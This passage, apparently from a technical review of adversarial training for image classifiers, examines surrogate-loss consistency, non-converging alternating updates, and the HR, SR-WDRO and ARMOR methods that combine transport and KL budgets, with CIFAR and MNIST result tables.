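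The $\rho$-margin loss has that guarantee but is hard to optimise in practice, because it is flat for negative scores $\alpha$ and so gives no gradient at misclassified points, where one is most useful for training. Convex losses that are strictly decreasing for negative scores avoid this problem, which probably partly explains why they are still used despite the negative theorem.

Earlier papers on adversarial consistency partly contradict one another. Meunier and colleagues trace some of the confusion to Bao and colleagues, and later Awasthi and colleagues, counting a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that definition, convex losses fail to be consistent even without an attacker. If a single input has each label half the time, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which counts as wrong every time, while always predicting the same label would be wrong only half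 the time. Meunier and colleagues instead assign a label to a score of zero, and convex losses still fail under attack.

The other source is calibration, a property of the surrogate that is checked one input at a time. In ordinary classification, calibration and consistency are equivalent. Under attack, the loss at one input depends on the scores at its neighbours, so calibration is necessary for consistency but may not be enough. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted losses such as the shifted sigmoid are calibrated, and conjectured that they are also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem confirmed the conjecture.

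### When cross-entropy is consistent after all

The example against convex losses is extreme because the classes are identical and the attacker can move any input anywhere in the data. At the other extreme, Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier has no robust errors, any loss calibrated for ordinary classification is also adversarially consistent. Such a classifier exists when the two classes are more than twice the attack budget apart.

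Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that for data with a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is adversarially consistent exactly when all the adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible robust error, and there may be several. Frank treats two of them as equivalent if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree also has the lowest robust error.

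For two equally likely classes with one-dimensional normal distributions, means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, Frank reports that the best classifiers are equivalent exactly when the budget is below 1, half the distance between the means. At a budget of 0.5, a threshold at zero has a robust error of 31%. Once the budget reaches 1, the attacker can shift the two distributions on top of each other, so no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. Always predicting $+1$ and always predicting $-1$ both achieve 50%, but many classifiers between them do not. For example, at a budget of 1.5, the threshold at zero has a robust error of 69%.

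Uniqueness can hold even when the budget is large. If both distributions have mean zero and different variances, the best classifiers are equivalent at every budget. Frank also cites a distribution for which the best classifiers are not equivalent at any positive budget, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. Methods for checking equivalence work mainly in one dimension, and finding general conditions remains an open problem. For images, the theory therefore gives some reassurance when the classes are well separated relative to the budget, but no practical test for the remaining cases.

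Consistency also doesn't guarantee that error falls quickly as the surrogate loss falls, so a classifier might need an extremely low surrogate loss before its error rate became acceptable. Without an attacker, an excess logistic loss of 0.001 allows an excess error of about 4.5 percentage points. If no input has a label probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound falls to about 0.3 points. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves linear bounds for robust error under a similar condition on the label probabilities after an optimal attack. The paper also gives bounds for convex losses on any distribution for which they are adversarially consistent. Whether these bounds are as tight as possible remains open.

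### When alternating updates go round in circles

Even with a shared loss and exact attacks, the training procedure may not converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier with a hinge loss and an l2 penalty on its weights. In each round, the attacker finds the worst l-infinity perturbation for the current weights, and the model then refits completely to the perturbed data.

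The features are assumed to be independent given the label, with means of opposite sign in the two classes. A feature is non-robust if the attack budget is at least the absolute value of its mean. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones, and the budget is 0.3. If its weight is positive, the attack shifts the positive mean to −0.2, and the refitted weight is zero or negative. If its weight is negative, the attack shifts the positive mean to 0.4, and the refitted weight is zero or positive, so each refit corrects for the last attack but exposes the model to the opposite one.

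Balcan and colleagues proved that this process does not converge when the data has one robust feature and enough weak, non-robust ones, and the weight penalty is strong enough. In every round, the model keeps a share of its weight on the non-robust features, and the signs of those weights keep changing.

Yet the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. At the example's equilibrium, the attack shifts the feature's positive mean by only 0.1, to zero. The feature then carries no useful information, so the model gives it zero weight, and the attacker gains nothing from shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores all non-robust features.

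The alternating refits cause the problem, since the min-max objective itself is well behaved. Balcan and colleagues showed that directly minimising the closed-form objective for a linear classifier also gives a robust classifier. Ordinary adversarial training takes one small step after each attack rather than refitting fully, so it should be less prone to such large reversals. The result is mainly a warning against fitting a model too closely to old perturbations before computing new ones.

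Newer game-theoretic work studies conflicts between training examples. AT-Field, presented at AAAI in January 2026, builds on a proof that examples in different batches can form a game with no potential function, meaning that no single quantity tracks every player's improvement. Gradient descent can then cycle, with an update on one batch undoing progress on another, and even the training loss may not converge. AT-Field finds such examples and puts them in the same batch, so that each update accounts for the conflict. Its developers report higher accuracy and robustness when they add it to existing training methods. AT-Field can help with cycling, but it cannot make an inconsistent surrogate consistent because regrouping the batches leaves the attack and the average training loss unchanged.

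## Adding a KL budget for sampling error to the attack budget

A consistent loss and a training procedure that converges ensure good performance only on the attacked training sample. Bennouna and colleagues' holistic robust (HR) training and Liu and colleagues' statistically robust Wasserstein DRO (SR-WDRO) add a KL budget for sampling error to the attack budget to reduce robust overfitting. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* also reports severe overfitting in adversarially robust models, but uses a Wasserstein ball instead of the KL budget.

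### Why adversarial training overfits

Even ordinary training makes a model look better on its training data than on new data. Suppose we fit model 1 to one sample and model 2 to a second, independent sample of the same size. Model 2 has the lowest loss that any model can reach on sample 2, so its training loss is no higher than model 1's average loss on that sample. Model 1's loss there is a test loss, because sample 2 is new to it. Since the two samples are interchangeable, the expected test loss is at least as high as the expected training loss.

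Bennouna and colleagues extended this argument to adversarial training. Let both models be products of adversarial training, and attack sample 2 in two ways. Write $S^{(1)}$ for the sample with the perturbations that are worst for model 1, $S^{(2)}$ for the sample with those that are worst for model 2, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the two models' average losses. The expected gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is then

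$$\mathbb E\big[\ell_1(S^{(1)})-\ell_2(S^{(2)})\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\ell_1(S^{(1)})-\ell_1(S^{(2)})\big]}_{\text{adversary shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\ell_1(S^{(2)})-\ell_2(S^{(2)})\big]}_{\text{ordinary gap on attacked data}}.$$

The adversary shift is never negative, because no perturbations raise model 1's loss more than the ones chosen against it. The other term is the gap that ordinary training would have if the attacked data were a fixed dataset. Suppose model 1 has a loss of 1.6 under attacks chosen against it and 1.2 under attacks chosen against model 2, and model 2 has a loss of 0.9 under its own attacks. The total gap of 0.7 then consists of an adversary shift of 0.4 (1.6 − 1.2) and an ordinary gap of 0.3 (1.2 − 0.9). Bennouna and colleagues interpret a large shift as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the perturbations used in training.

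The second term is an ordinary gap only under the saddle-point assumption that each model is the best possible one for the perturbations chosen against it, with those perturbations held fixed. In the earlier one-parameter model, the two perturbations give losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-2\theta$, and the worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta=0$. If the attacker uses only the first perturbation, lowering $\theta$ reduces the loss, so the assumption fails. It holds if the attacker uses the first perturbation two thirds of the time and the second one third, because the average loss is then 1 for every $\theta$.

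This saddle point exists when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression. It is not guaranteed to exist for neural networks, although Bennouna and colleagues cite work suggesting that the assumption may hold approximately. Liu and colleagues prove a similar minimax theorem for their objective, again only for losses convex in the parameters.

The decomposition does not fully explain robust overfitting. It shows that adversarial training has at least as large a gap as ordinary training on the attacked data. But robust overfitting is surprising compared with ordinary training on clean data, and the theorem does not compare those two gaps. The theorem also describes only models that have fully minimised their objective, so it cannot explain why robust test accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls.

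### Moving the data and then reweighting it

Both methods build their ambiguity set in two steps, through an intermediate distribution $R$. The HR set is

$$\Big\{Q:\ \text{some } R \text{ satisfies } \mathrm{LP}_{\mathcal N}(\hat P_n, R)\le\alpha \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)\le r\Big\}.$$

The Lévy-Prokhorov step lets probability move within $\mathcal N$ and lets a share $\alpha$ of it move anywhere. The KL step then changes the weights. The set $\mathcal N$ covers perturbed test inputs, $\alpha$ covers poisoned training points, and $r$ covers sampling error.

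The SR-WDRO set replaces the first step with a Wasserstein distance:

$$\Big\{Q:\ \text{some } R \text{ satisfies } W_p(\hat P_n, R)\le\epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)\le\gamma\Big\}.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ is now an average over the data, with no separate allowance for poisoning.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines whether $Q$ can put probability on new points. The KL ball discussed earlier used $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)$, which confines $Q$ to the sample. With $\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,Q)$, $Q$ must be positive wherever $R$ is, but it can also be positive elsewhere. Moving a share $m$ of the probability to new points and scaling down the rest proportionally gives a divergence of $-\ln(1-m)$, so a budget of 0.1 allows up to 9.5% of the probability to move.

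Bennouna and Van Parys introduced the HR set for general decision problems in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022). *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data* (2021) notes that using KL distances alone may lead to fragile decisions when the data shifts.

### Why the KL budget needs a small transport step

A little movement before the KL step lets the ambiguity set contain a continuous true distribution, which a KL ball around the sample cannot do alone. Call the true distribution $P$, and divide the space of possible examples into small cells. Let $f_c$ be the share of the sample in cell $c$ and $p_c$ the true probability of that cell. Now build $R$ by spreading the training points in each cell over the cell in the same proportions as $P$. The divergence is then

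$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P) = \sum_c f_c \ln\frac{f_c}{p_c},$$

which is finite. No point has left its cell, so the transport step needs a radius no larger than a cell. The KL step only has to cover the difference between the sample's frequencies and the true ones. If two cells each have a true probability of 0.5, and 100 examples fall 60 in one and 40 in the other, the divergence is 0.020.

Bennouna and colleagues use a version of this argument from large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. They let every point move by up to $\delta$ and let a share $\delta$ of the probability move further. The chance that the true distribution still lies outside a KL budget of $r$ is at most $e^{-rn}$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $n$. That factor grows extremely fast with the number of cells, which matters for the certificates below.

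### Finding the weights and updating the model

HR training adds one step to PGD training. For each batch of $n$ examples, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD on every image and record the loss $L_i$ at the perturbed image.
2. Find the weights $p_i$ that make $\sum_i p_i L_i$ as large as possible, subject to $\sum_i p_i = 1$ and $\frac1n\sum_i \ln\frac{1/n}{p_i} \le r$.
3. Update the model on the weighted average loss, with the perturbations and weights fixed.

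The attack, the weights and the update all use the same loss, so Danskin's theorem supports the update as it does in standard adversarial training. The same reservations about inexact attacks apply.

At the solution, each weight is proportional to $1/(\eta-L_i)$, where $\eta$ is a number above the highest loss, chosen so that the weights use up the KL budget. For four examples and a budget of 0.1, $\eta$ is about 3.38:

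| Loss under attack | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.157 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.173 |
| 1.0 | 0.250 | 0.209 |
| 2.3 | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The mean loss rises from 1.00 to 1.39, and the hardest example now has almost three times as much influence on the update as the easiest. Reversing the order of the KL gives exponential weights and a mean of 1.37, so the order makes little difference as long as all the probability stays on these four examples.

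HR's exact weight problem also allows some weight on the worst possible example, even if nothing like it is in the sample. If that example has a loss of 5, the worst case gives it a weight of 0.071, and the mean loss becomes 1.46. Since nobody can search all possible images, Bennouna and colleagues substitute the highest loss in the batch, here 2.3. When $\alpha = 0$, this makes the extra term useless, because adding the same weight to the example already in the batch raises the mean just as much and makes the divergence smaller.

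A positive $\alpha$ changes the weights. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst case first moves 0.1 of the weight from the example with a loss of 0.2 to a point with a loss of 2.3, which raises the mean to 1.21. The KL step then raises it to 1.59. Training against this worst case helped against poisoning in the experiments, which seems strange because mislabelled training images tend to have high losses and so gain weight.

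Solving for the weights one batch at a time also understates the worst case over the whole sample, because weight cannot move from a low-loss batch to a high-loss one. If the four examples came in two batches, one with losses of 0.2 and 0.5 and the other with 1.0 and 2.3, the two worst cases would average 1.17, compared with 1.39 for all four together. The difference is much smaller for batches of a hundred or more.

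SR-WDRO solves the same weight problem, without the extra example, but finds its perturbations with UDR. UDR's transport cost allows an image to leave the attack ball but penalizes it for doing so. After each batch, SR-WDRO raises the penalty if the average transport cost was above the budget and lowers it if the average was below. It clips the perturbed images only to the valid pixel range, so some of them may be further than $\epsilon$ from the original.

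Choosing the perturbations before the weights is exact when every image has its own budget, since a higher loss at any image can only raise the weighted total. It is not exact when the budget limits the average perturbation across images. If two images have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and moving either would raise its loss equally, the attack should use the shared budget on the second, but SR-WDRO moves the images before it computes the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better approximation would be welcome.

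The weight problem depends on the batch size, not the size of the network. Bennouna and colleagues found that replacing PGD training with HR increased the time per epoch on CIFAR-10 from 2.60 minutes to 2.75, or 6%. For a small network on MNIST, the time rose from 0.28 minutes to 1.30. Liu and colleagues measured an increase of 12.7% for SR-WDRO on CIFAR-10.

### What the certificates require

Both methods come with a certificate, a guarantee that the worst-case training loss is probably at least as high as the loss on new data. For SR-WDRO, let $D$ be the largest distance between any two possible examples, and let $m(\delta)$ be the covering number, the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover all possible examples. With probability at least

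$$1 - \left(\frac4\delta\right)^{m(\delta)} e^{-\gamma n}, \qquad \delta = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{D+1}\right)^p,$$

the expected loss on new data is no higher than the worst-case training loss, for all models at once. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, unlike Sinha and colleagues' bound. The guarantee also doesn't need a limit on how steeply the loss changes with the input.

The difficulty is the covering number. Consider the settings of the CIFAR-10 experiments, with $\gamma = 0.1$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, and suppose $p = 1$ and $D = 1$. This gives $\delta = 4/255$ and $4/\delta = 255$. The probability is above zero only if $m(\delta)\ln 255$ is less than $\gamma n = 5{,}000$, so the covering number must be below about 900. In the l-infinity norm, covering a unit cube takes about 32 balls along each dimension, so a 26-dimensional cube needs $32^{26}$ balls,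 or about $10^{39}$. Even a two-dimensional square needs 1,024, which is slightly too many.

Liu and colleagues accept that the condition may seem strong, but argue that the covering number is not excessively large in practice because real images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. They cite estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet. But the calculation above already uses their estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10.

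A 26-dimensional set could need fewer balls than a cube if it were very thin in most directions. But to satisfy the condition, all 50,000 training images would have to fit into about 900 balls, an average of about 55 images per ball. Two images in the same ball differ by at most 8/255 in every pixel value, so a person could hardly tell them apart. CIFAR-10 images are plainly not that similar, so the number of balls under the reply's assumption, though smaller, is still far too large.

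Two more conditions limit how well the SR-WDRO theorem applies to the experiments. The classification version of the method assigns a very large cost $M$ to changing a label, which raises $D$ to at least $M$ and makes $\delta$ much smaller. The certificate for attacked test inputs also requires a training budget larger than the test budget, but the main comparison sets both to 8/255.

The certificate for HR has the same form, with $r$ in place of $\gamma$. It requires $\mathcal N$ to exceed the real attack by a margin $\delta$ in every direction, and $\alpha$ to exceed the share of poisoned points by at least $\delta$, so $\alpha$ must be positive even for clean training data. The certificate therefore doesn't apply to Bennouna and colleagues' experiment on robust overfitting, which used $\alpha = 0$.

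In the main text of their paper, the guarantee holds with probability $1 - e^{-rn+O(1)}$. The $O(1)$ term is $m(\delta)\ln(4/\delta)$, which doesn't grow with the sample but is enormous for images. They also prove that no estimate of the loss can be lower than HR's and still have a failure probability that falls as fast as $e^{-rn}$ against every distribution and attacker. This is a good reason to combine the distances in this way when data is plentiful relative to the covering number, but it gives no assurance at 50,000 images.

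The KL budgets used in practice are also far larger than sampling error for a single fixed model would justify. A small budget $r$ raises the mean loss by about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations of the losses. For $r = 0.1$, this is 0.45 standard deviations, which for 50,000 examples is about 100 standard errors of the mean. Allowing for two standard errors would take a budget of only 0.00004. The budget needs to be larger than this because training chooses among many models, but we can't determine from the theorem how much larger at this sample size. A KL budget of 0.1 is therefore best treated as a regularisation setting to tune.

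### HR training against PGD training

To test HR on robust overfitting, Bennouna and colleagues repeated Rice and colleagues' experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. The robust error rates were:

| Training | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 46.8% |
| TRADES | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| HR | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| PGD with early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

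HR's final checkpoint was 4.3 points better than PGD training's, and the model's loss on attacked test images fell throughout training instead of rising sharply. But early stopping beat HR by another 2.7 points. Bennouna and colleagues argue that early stopping could be unreliable because PGD training's error changes steeply around its best checkpoint. It could be with very little data, but 1,000 held-out images were enough for Rice and colleagues.

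The improvement in test loss was more striking than the improvement in error. Late in PGD training, the error rate levels off while the loss keeps rising, because the model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. HR avoids this, so it may be worth using where people rely on the model's probabilities as well as its predictions. Hu and colleagues' theorem also suggests that reweighting should affect the surrogate loss more than the ranking of classifiers by error.

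Bennouna and colleagues then compared methods on several combinations of problems, with ten trials each. To create sampling error, they trained on a random 25% of CIFAR-10. For poisoning, they changed 10% of the training labels at random. The attack was ten-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. The mean error rates were:

| Training data and test | Ordinary training | KL budget only | PGD | HR |
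|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, clean test | 9.4% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| All data, attacked test | 35.4% | 38.1% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| 25% of data, attacked test | 43.9% | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| 25% of data, poisoned, clean test | 28.8% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
| 25% of data, poisoned, attacked test | 52.2% | 49.9% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

HR had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, in every setting. It has an advantage in this comparison because ordinary training, PGD training and the KL-only method are all special cases of it. HR's three budgets were chosen from 64 combinations using a validation set, while PGD had only four candidate settings. On the poisoned data with a clean test, HR had the same error as a method that used $\alpha$ alone, so the other two budgets did not reduce the error there.

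HR's lead over PGD training under attack was 1.7 points with all the data but only 0.8 points with a quarter of it, although a budget for sampling error should help most when data is scarce. The largest gains over PGD came with poisoned data, where $\alpha$ can help. The table is therefore stronger evidence for combining all three budgets than for adding KL to the attack budget.

Bennouna and colleagues also found that HR's training loss, unlike that of the other methods, was usually higher than its loss on attacked test data. This is consistent with the certificate, but it could also follow simply from giving the hardest examples more weight. A held-out set gives a more direct check. With 1,000 held-out images, a measured robust error of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, though only for the attack used.

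### SR-WDRO against PGD training

Liu and colleagues compared SR-WDRO with PGD training, UDR and HR over 200 epochs, with three seeds for each method. The accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean | Ten-step PGD, final | Ten-step PGD, best | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.8% | 45.2% | 52.9% | 41.6% |
| UDR | 83.9% | 46.6% | 53.2% | 42.8% |
| HR | 84.0% | 47.3% | 51.2% | 42.0% |
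| SR-WDRO | 83.3% | 48.6% | 52.0% | 44.1% |

SR-WDRO had the highest accuracy at the end of training, 3.4 points above PGD training, and lost the least from its peak. Adding the KL budget to PGD training gives HR, and adding it to UDR gives SR-WDRO. In both cases, the budget raised final accuracy by about 2 points but lowered the best accuracy, by 1.7 points for PGD training and 1.3 for UDR. The smaller drop therefore comes partly from a lower peak, as with the SiLU networks that Singla and colleagues trained.

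The AutoAttack column has no checkpoint label. Its results are probably from the final checkpoint, because PGD training scored 42.9% under 200 PGD steps in the same test, close to its final accuracy and far below its best. If so, SR-WDRO's 2.4-point advantage is over an overfitted model. Croce and Hein's standard ResNet-18 scored higher than all four models in the table, so a well-chosen PGD checkpoint probably would too.

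HR's gain over PGD training shrinks from 2.2 points under ten-step PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, a gain that is within the noise. SR-WDRO keeps more of its gain. This might be because a soft attack boundary and a KL budget work better together, but three seeds are too few to be confident.

The KL budget helped less on CIFAR-100. Final accuracy under ten-step PGD was 23.1% for SR-WDRO, 21.9% for PGD training and 21.2% for HR, so HR did slightly worse than the method it was meant to improve. The best checkpoint from PGD training reached 29.4%. SR-WDRO still lost 5.9 points from its peak, so most of the robust overfitting remained. With a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the results were more like those for the ResNet-18. SR-WDRO had higher final accuracy than PGD training, 51.3% against 48.8%, but its best checkpoint was worse, at 53.9% against 55.6%.

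SR-WDRO can train on perturbations larger than 8/255, so some of its robustness might come from a larger effective attack budget. Liu and colleagues' other experiments help to check this, because they also trained at larger budgets and tested at 8/255:

| Training | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 84.8% | 41.6% |
| PGD | 10/255 | 82.3% | 43.2% |
| PGD | 12/255 | 79.6% | 44.5% |
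| SR-WDRO | 8/255 | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| SR-WDRO | 12/255 | 76.3% | 46.9% |

A larger attack budget raises the AutoAttack score of plain PGD training. However, among models trained to the end, SR-WDRO at 8/255 did better than PGD training at 10/255 on both clean and attacked images.

Liu and colleagues also tested all four models from the main comparison against smaller attacks, because their certificate requires the training budget to exceed the test budget. Under AutoAttack, SR-WDRO's lead over PGD training fell from 2.4 points at 8/255 to 1.8 at 6/255 and 0.6 at 4/255. They see these results as support for the theorem, but the support is weak because the theorem bounds SR-WDRO's loss, not its lead over other methods.

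Changing the training loss affected the final checkpoint more than adding the KL budget did. In the same experiments, plain TRADES finished at 51.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 2.5 points above SR-WDRO, with a clean accuracy of 82.7%. Its best checkpoint reached 53.5% under the same attack. When Liu and colleagues combined SR-WDRO with TRADES, the best accuracy under attack was almost unchanged at 53.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 81.8%.

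A larger KL budget reduces robust overfitting further, especially in the loss, but lowers clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from 84.8% with no KL budget to 80.4% at $\gamma = 0.2$, and they chose 0.1 as a compromise. The 84.8% matches PGD training, but SR-WDRO without its KL budget should reduce to UDR, which had 83.9%. The KL budget may therefore have lowered clean accuracy by closer to 3.5 points than 4.4. Even a budget of 0.1 is hard to justify on accuracy alone for anyone with enough held-out data to stop training early, since it lowered both clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy.

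## Other ways to combine transport and divergence

HR and SR-WDRO move the training data before reweighting it, with a separate budget for each step. In *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, Jeremiah Birrell and Reza Ebrahimi reverse the order and use a single budget for both steps. Wang and colleagues, who cited the proof that the inner maximisation is NP-hard, keep the weight of every training example fixed and use the divergence to penalise the attack on each example for concentrating on a few perturbations.

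### A shared budget

Birrell and Ebrahimi call their method ARMOR. It measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from the training sample by

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n) = \inf_R \big\{\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\hat P_n) + C(R,Q)\big\},$$

where $C(R,Q)$ is the least average cost of moving $R$ onto $Q$. The KL term pays for reweighting the sample into an intermediate distribution $R$, the transport term pays for moving $R$ to $Q$, and the infimum takes the cheapest $R$. Such a combination of two costs is an infimal convolution. If example $i$ ends up with weight $r_i$ relative to its original $1/n$, and its input moves to $x_i'$, the bill is

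$$\frac1n\sum_i \big[r_i\ln r_i + r_i\,c(x_i',x_i)\big].$$

ARMOR minimises the worst expected loss over every $Q$ with $D^c(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\le\rho$. As with a Wasserstein ball, a price $\lambda$ breaks this search into one problem per example. Write

$$L_i^\lambda = \max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\,c(x',x_i)\big\}$$

for the highest loss at example $i$ after subtracting the price of the move. For any $Q$ within budget, with $R$ as its intermediate distribution,

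$$\mathbb E_Q[L] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \mathbb E_Q[L]-\lambda C(R,Q)-\lambda\mathrm{KL}(R\|\hat P_n) \;\le\; \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i r_iL_i^\lambda-\lambda\mathrm{KL}(R\|\hat P_n) \;\le\; \lambda\rho+\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{L_i^\lambda/\lambda}\Big).$$

The first inequality follows from the budget, and the second from sending each example to its best destination. The third holds because the right side exceeds the left by $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $R$ to the distribution whose weights are proportional to $e^{L_i^\lambda/\lambda}$, and a KL divergence is never negative. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that the bound is an equality at the best $\lambda$ under mild conditions, mainly that the loss is bounded on one side and that leaving a point in place has zero transport cost. ARMOR therefore minimises the last expression over both $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

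Take the four losses from the HR example, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.3, and a budget of 0.1. If the inputs cannot move, $\lambda$ is about 1.92 and the weights are 0.150, 0.175, 0.227 and 0.447. Now suppose that moving any input by a distance $t$ raises its loss by $t$ and costs $t^2$:

| What the budget of 0.1 pays for | Weights | Distance each input moves | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 each | 0 | 1.00 |
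| Transport only | 0.250 each | 0.316 | 1.32 |
| Reweighting only | 0.150, 0.175, 0.227, 0.447 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Both | 0.171, 0.193, 0.236, 0.400 | 0.202 | 1.49 |

In the last row, reweighting uses 0.059 of the budget and transport uses 0.041. The split depends on the model, and if its losses rose twice as steeply with distance, transport would use about three quarters of the budget. A shared budget leaves one number to tune instead of two, but it doesn't set the size of the attack the model trains against.

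Reweighting before transport lets ARMOR calculate the perturbations for a given $\lambda$ first and the weights afterwards, without any approximation. Doubling an example's weight doubles both its contribution to the loss and its transport cost, wherever it moves, so its best destination doesn't depend on its weight. In SR-WDRO, where transport comes first, calculating in that order is only approximate.

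### The two limits

Multiplying the transport cost by a factor $r$ changes the balance between transport and reweighting. As $r$ grows with the budget fixed at $\rho$, the budget allows less and less transport, and the worst case approaches that of a KL ball of radius $\rho$. For the opposite limit, $r$ shrinks to zero and the budget has to shrink with it, to $r\rho$. The budget then allows less and less reweighting, but it still allows transport with an unscaled cost of up to $\rho$. These limits are the reweighting-only and transport-only rows in the example above. Birrell and Ebrahimi prove both limits for a compact space of examples and a loss with no downward jumps at limit points.

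The pure-divergence limit also requires every movement to have a positive cost, a condition that ARMOR's CIFAR experiments don't meet. ARMOR-TRADES and ARMOR-MART use the hard attack ball, where the cost is zero inside and infinite outside. Multiplying zero or infinity by $r$ changes nothing, so no choice of $r$ removes the attack. ARMOR-UDR uses UDR's soft ball, where the cost is also zero inside, and a large $r$ only turns it into the hard ball.

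With a hard ball, transport uses none of the budget, so all of $\rho$ goes to reweighting. ARMOR-TRADES is then TRADES with a log-average-exponential over examples instead of a plain average, and its attack budget stays at $\epsilon$. By Hu and colleagues' argument, this reweighting cannot change which of two classifiers has the higher robust accuracy, unless the worst-case error of both reaches 100%. Any gain must therefore come through the surrogate loss or from better generalisation.

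### What the order of the KL arguments changes

ARMOR uses $\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\hat P_n)$, with the sample second. HR and SR-WDRO put the distribution that comes before reweighting first. With four training examples and no transport, the two orders price these changes very differently:

| Change to the sample | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Put 10% of the probability on a new point | infinite | 0.105 |
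| Drop one of the four examples | 0.288 | infinite |

In ARMOR's order, probability can reach points outside the sample only through transport, whose cost grows with distance. With a squared-distance cost and a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the probability can move at most a distance of 1. The reverse order can put almost a tenth on the worst possible example, however far it is from the training data. The reverse order therefore suits sampling error better, since new data will contain examples unlike any in the sample. ARMOR's order suits a change in how common the existing kinds of example are.

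The order also determines whether an example can get zero weight. At a budget of $\ln 4 = 1.39$, ARMOR's order puts all the weight on the hardest of four examples, whereas the reverse order keeps every weight positive at any finite budget. At small budgets, as in the HR example, the order makes little difference.

ARMOR can use other divergences in place of KL. With the α-divergences, a family that includes Pearson's up to a constant factor, examples with losses below a threshold get a weight of exactly zero. For α = 2 and a budget of 0.82, the threshold for the four losses above is 0.5, so the two easiest examples get zero weight and the others get 0.217 and 0.783. Training recomputes the threshold as the model changes, so an example that becomes hard again gets a positive weight again.

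Birrell and Ebrahimi also tried the Rényi divergence, which approaches KL as its own parameter α approaches 1. They had to reverse the arguments because, for α above 1, this divergence is convex only in its second argument. The reversal allows weight on unseen points in theory, but their algorithm, like HR's, uses only the losses in the current batch, so in practice the weight stays on the sample.

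### ARMOR's results

For each batch, the KL version of ARMOR works as follows:

1. Start each perturbation at the original input plus a little noise.
2. Take several gradient steps to increase the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost.
3. Adjust $\lambda$ to lower the log-average-exponential objective for the batch.
4. Update the model on the same objective, with the perturbed inputs fixed.

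The objective requires little extra computation because it adds at most two numbers to the network's parameters. Birrell and Ebrahimi found that solving for $\lambda$ by bisection usually worked better than taking gradient steps on it, but required slightly more computation.

On MNIST, with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, PGD training reached 97.1% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and the KL version of ARMOR reached 97.7%. Adding clean images to the training loss raised ARMOR's accuracy to 98.1%. Another experiment tested whether the reweighting mattered by blending the worst-case weights with equal weights. Performance fell significantly as the weights became more equal, both with and without an attack.

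The CIFAR experiments used a ResNet-18 and l-infinity attacks. The budget was the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it was only 0.01, or about 2.6/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.4% | 42.5% | 72.4% | 39.3% |
| UDR | 81.7% | 48.4% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| ARMOR-UDR | 80.3% | 48.6% | 70.5% | 43.8% |
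| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 49.9% | 69.6% | 47.8% |
| ARMOR-TRADES | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 44.8% |
| UDR-MART | 80.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| ARMOR-MART | 81.0% | 50.6% | 65.5% | 50.2% |

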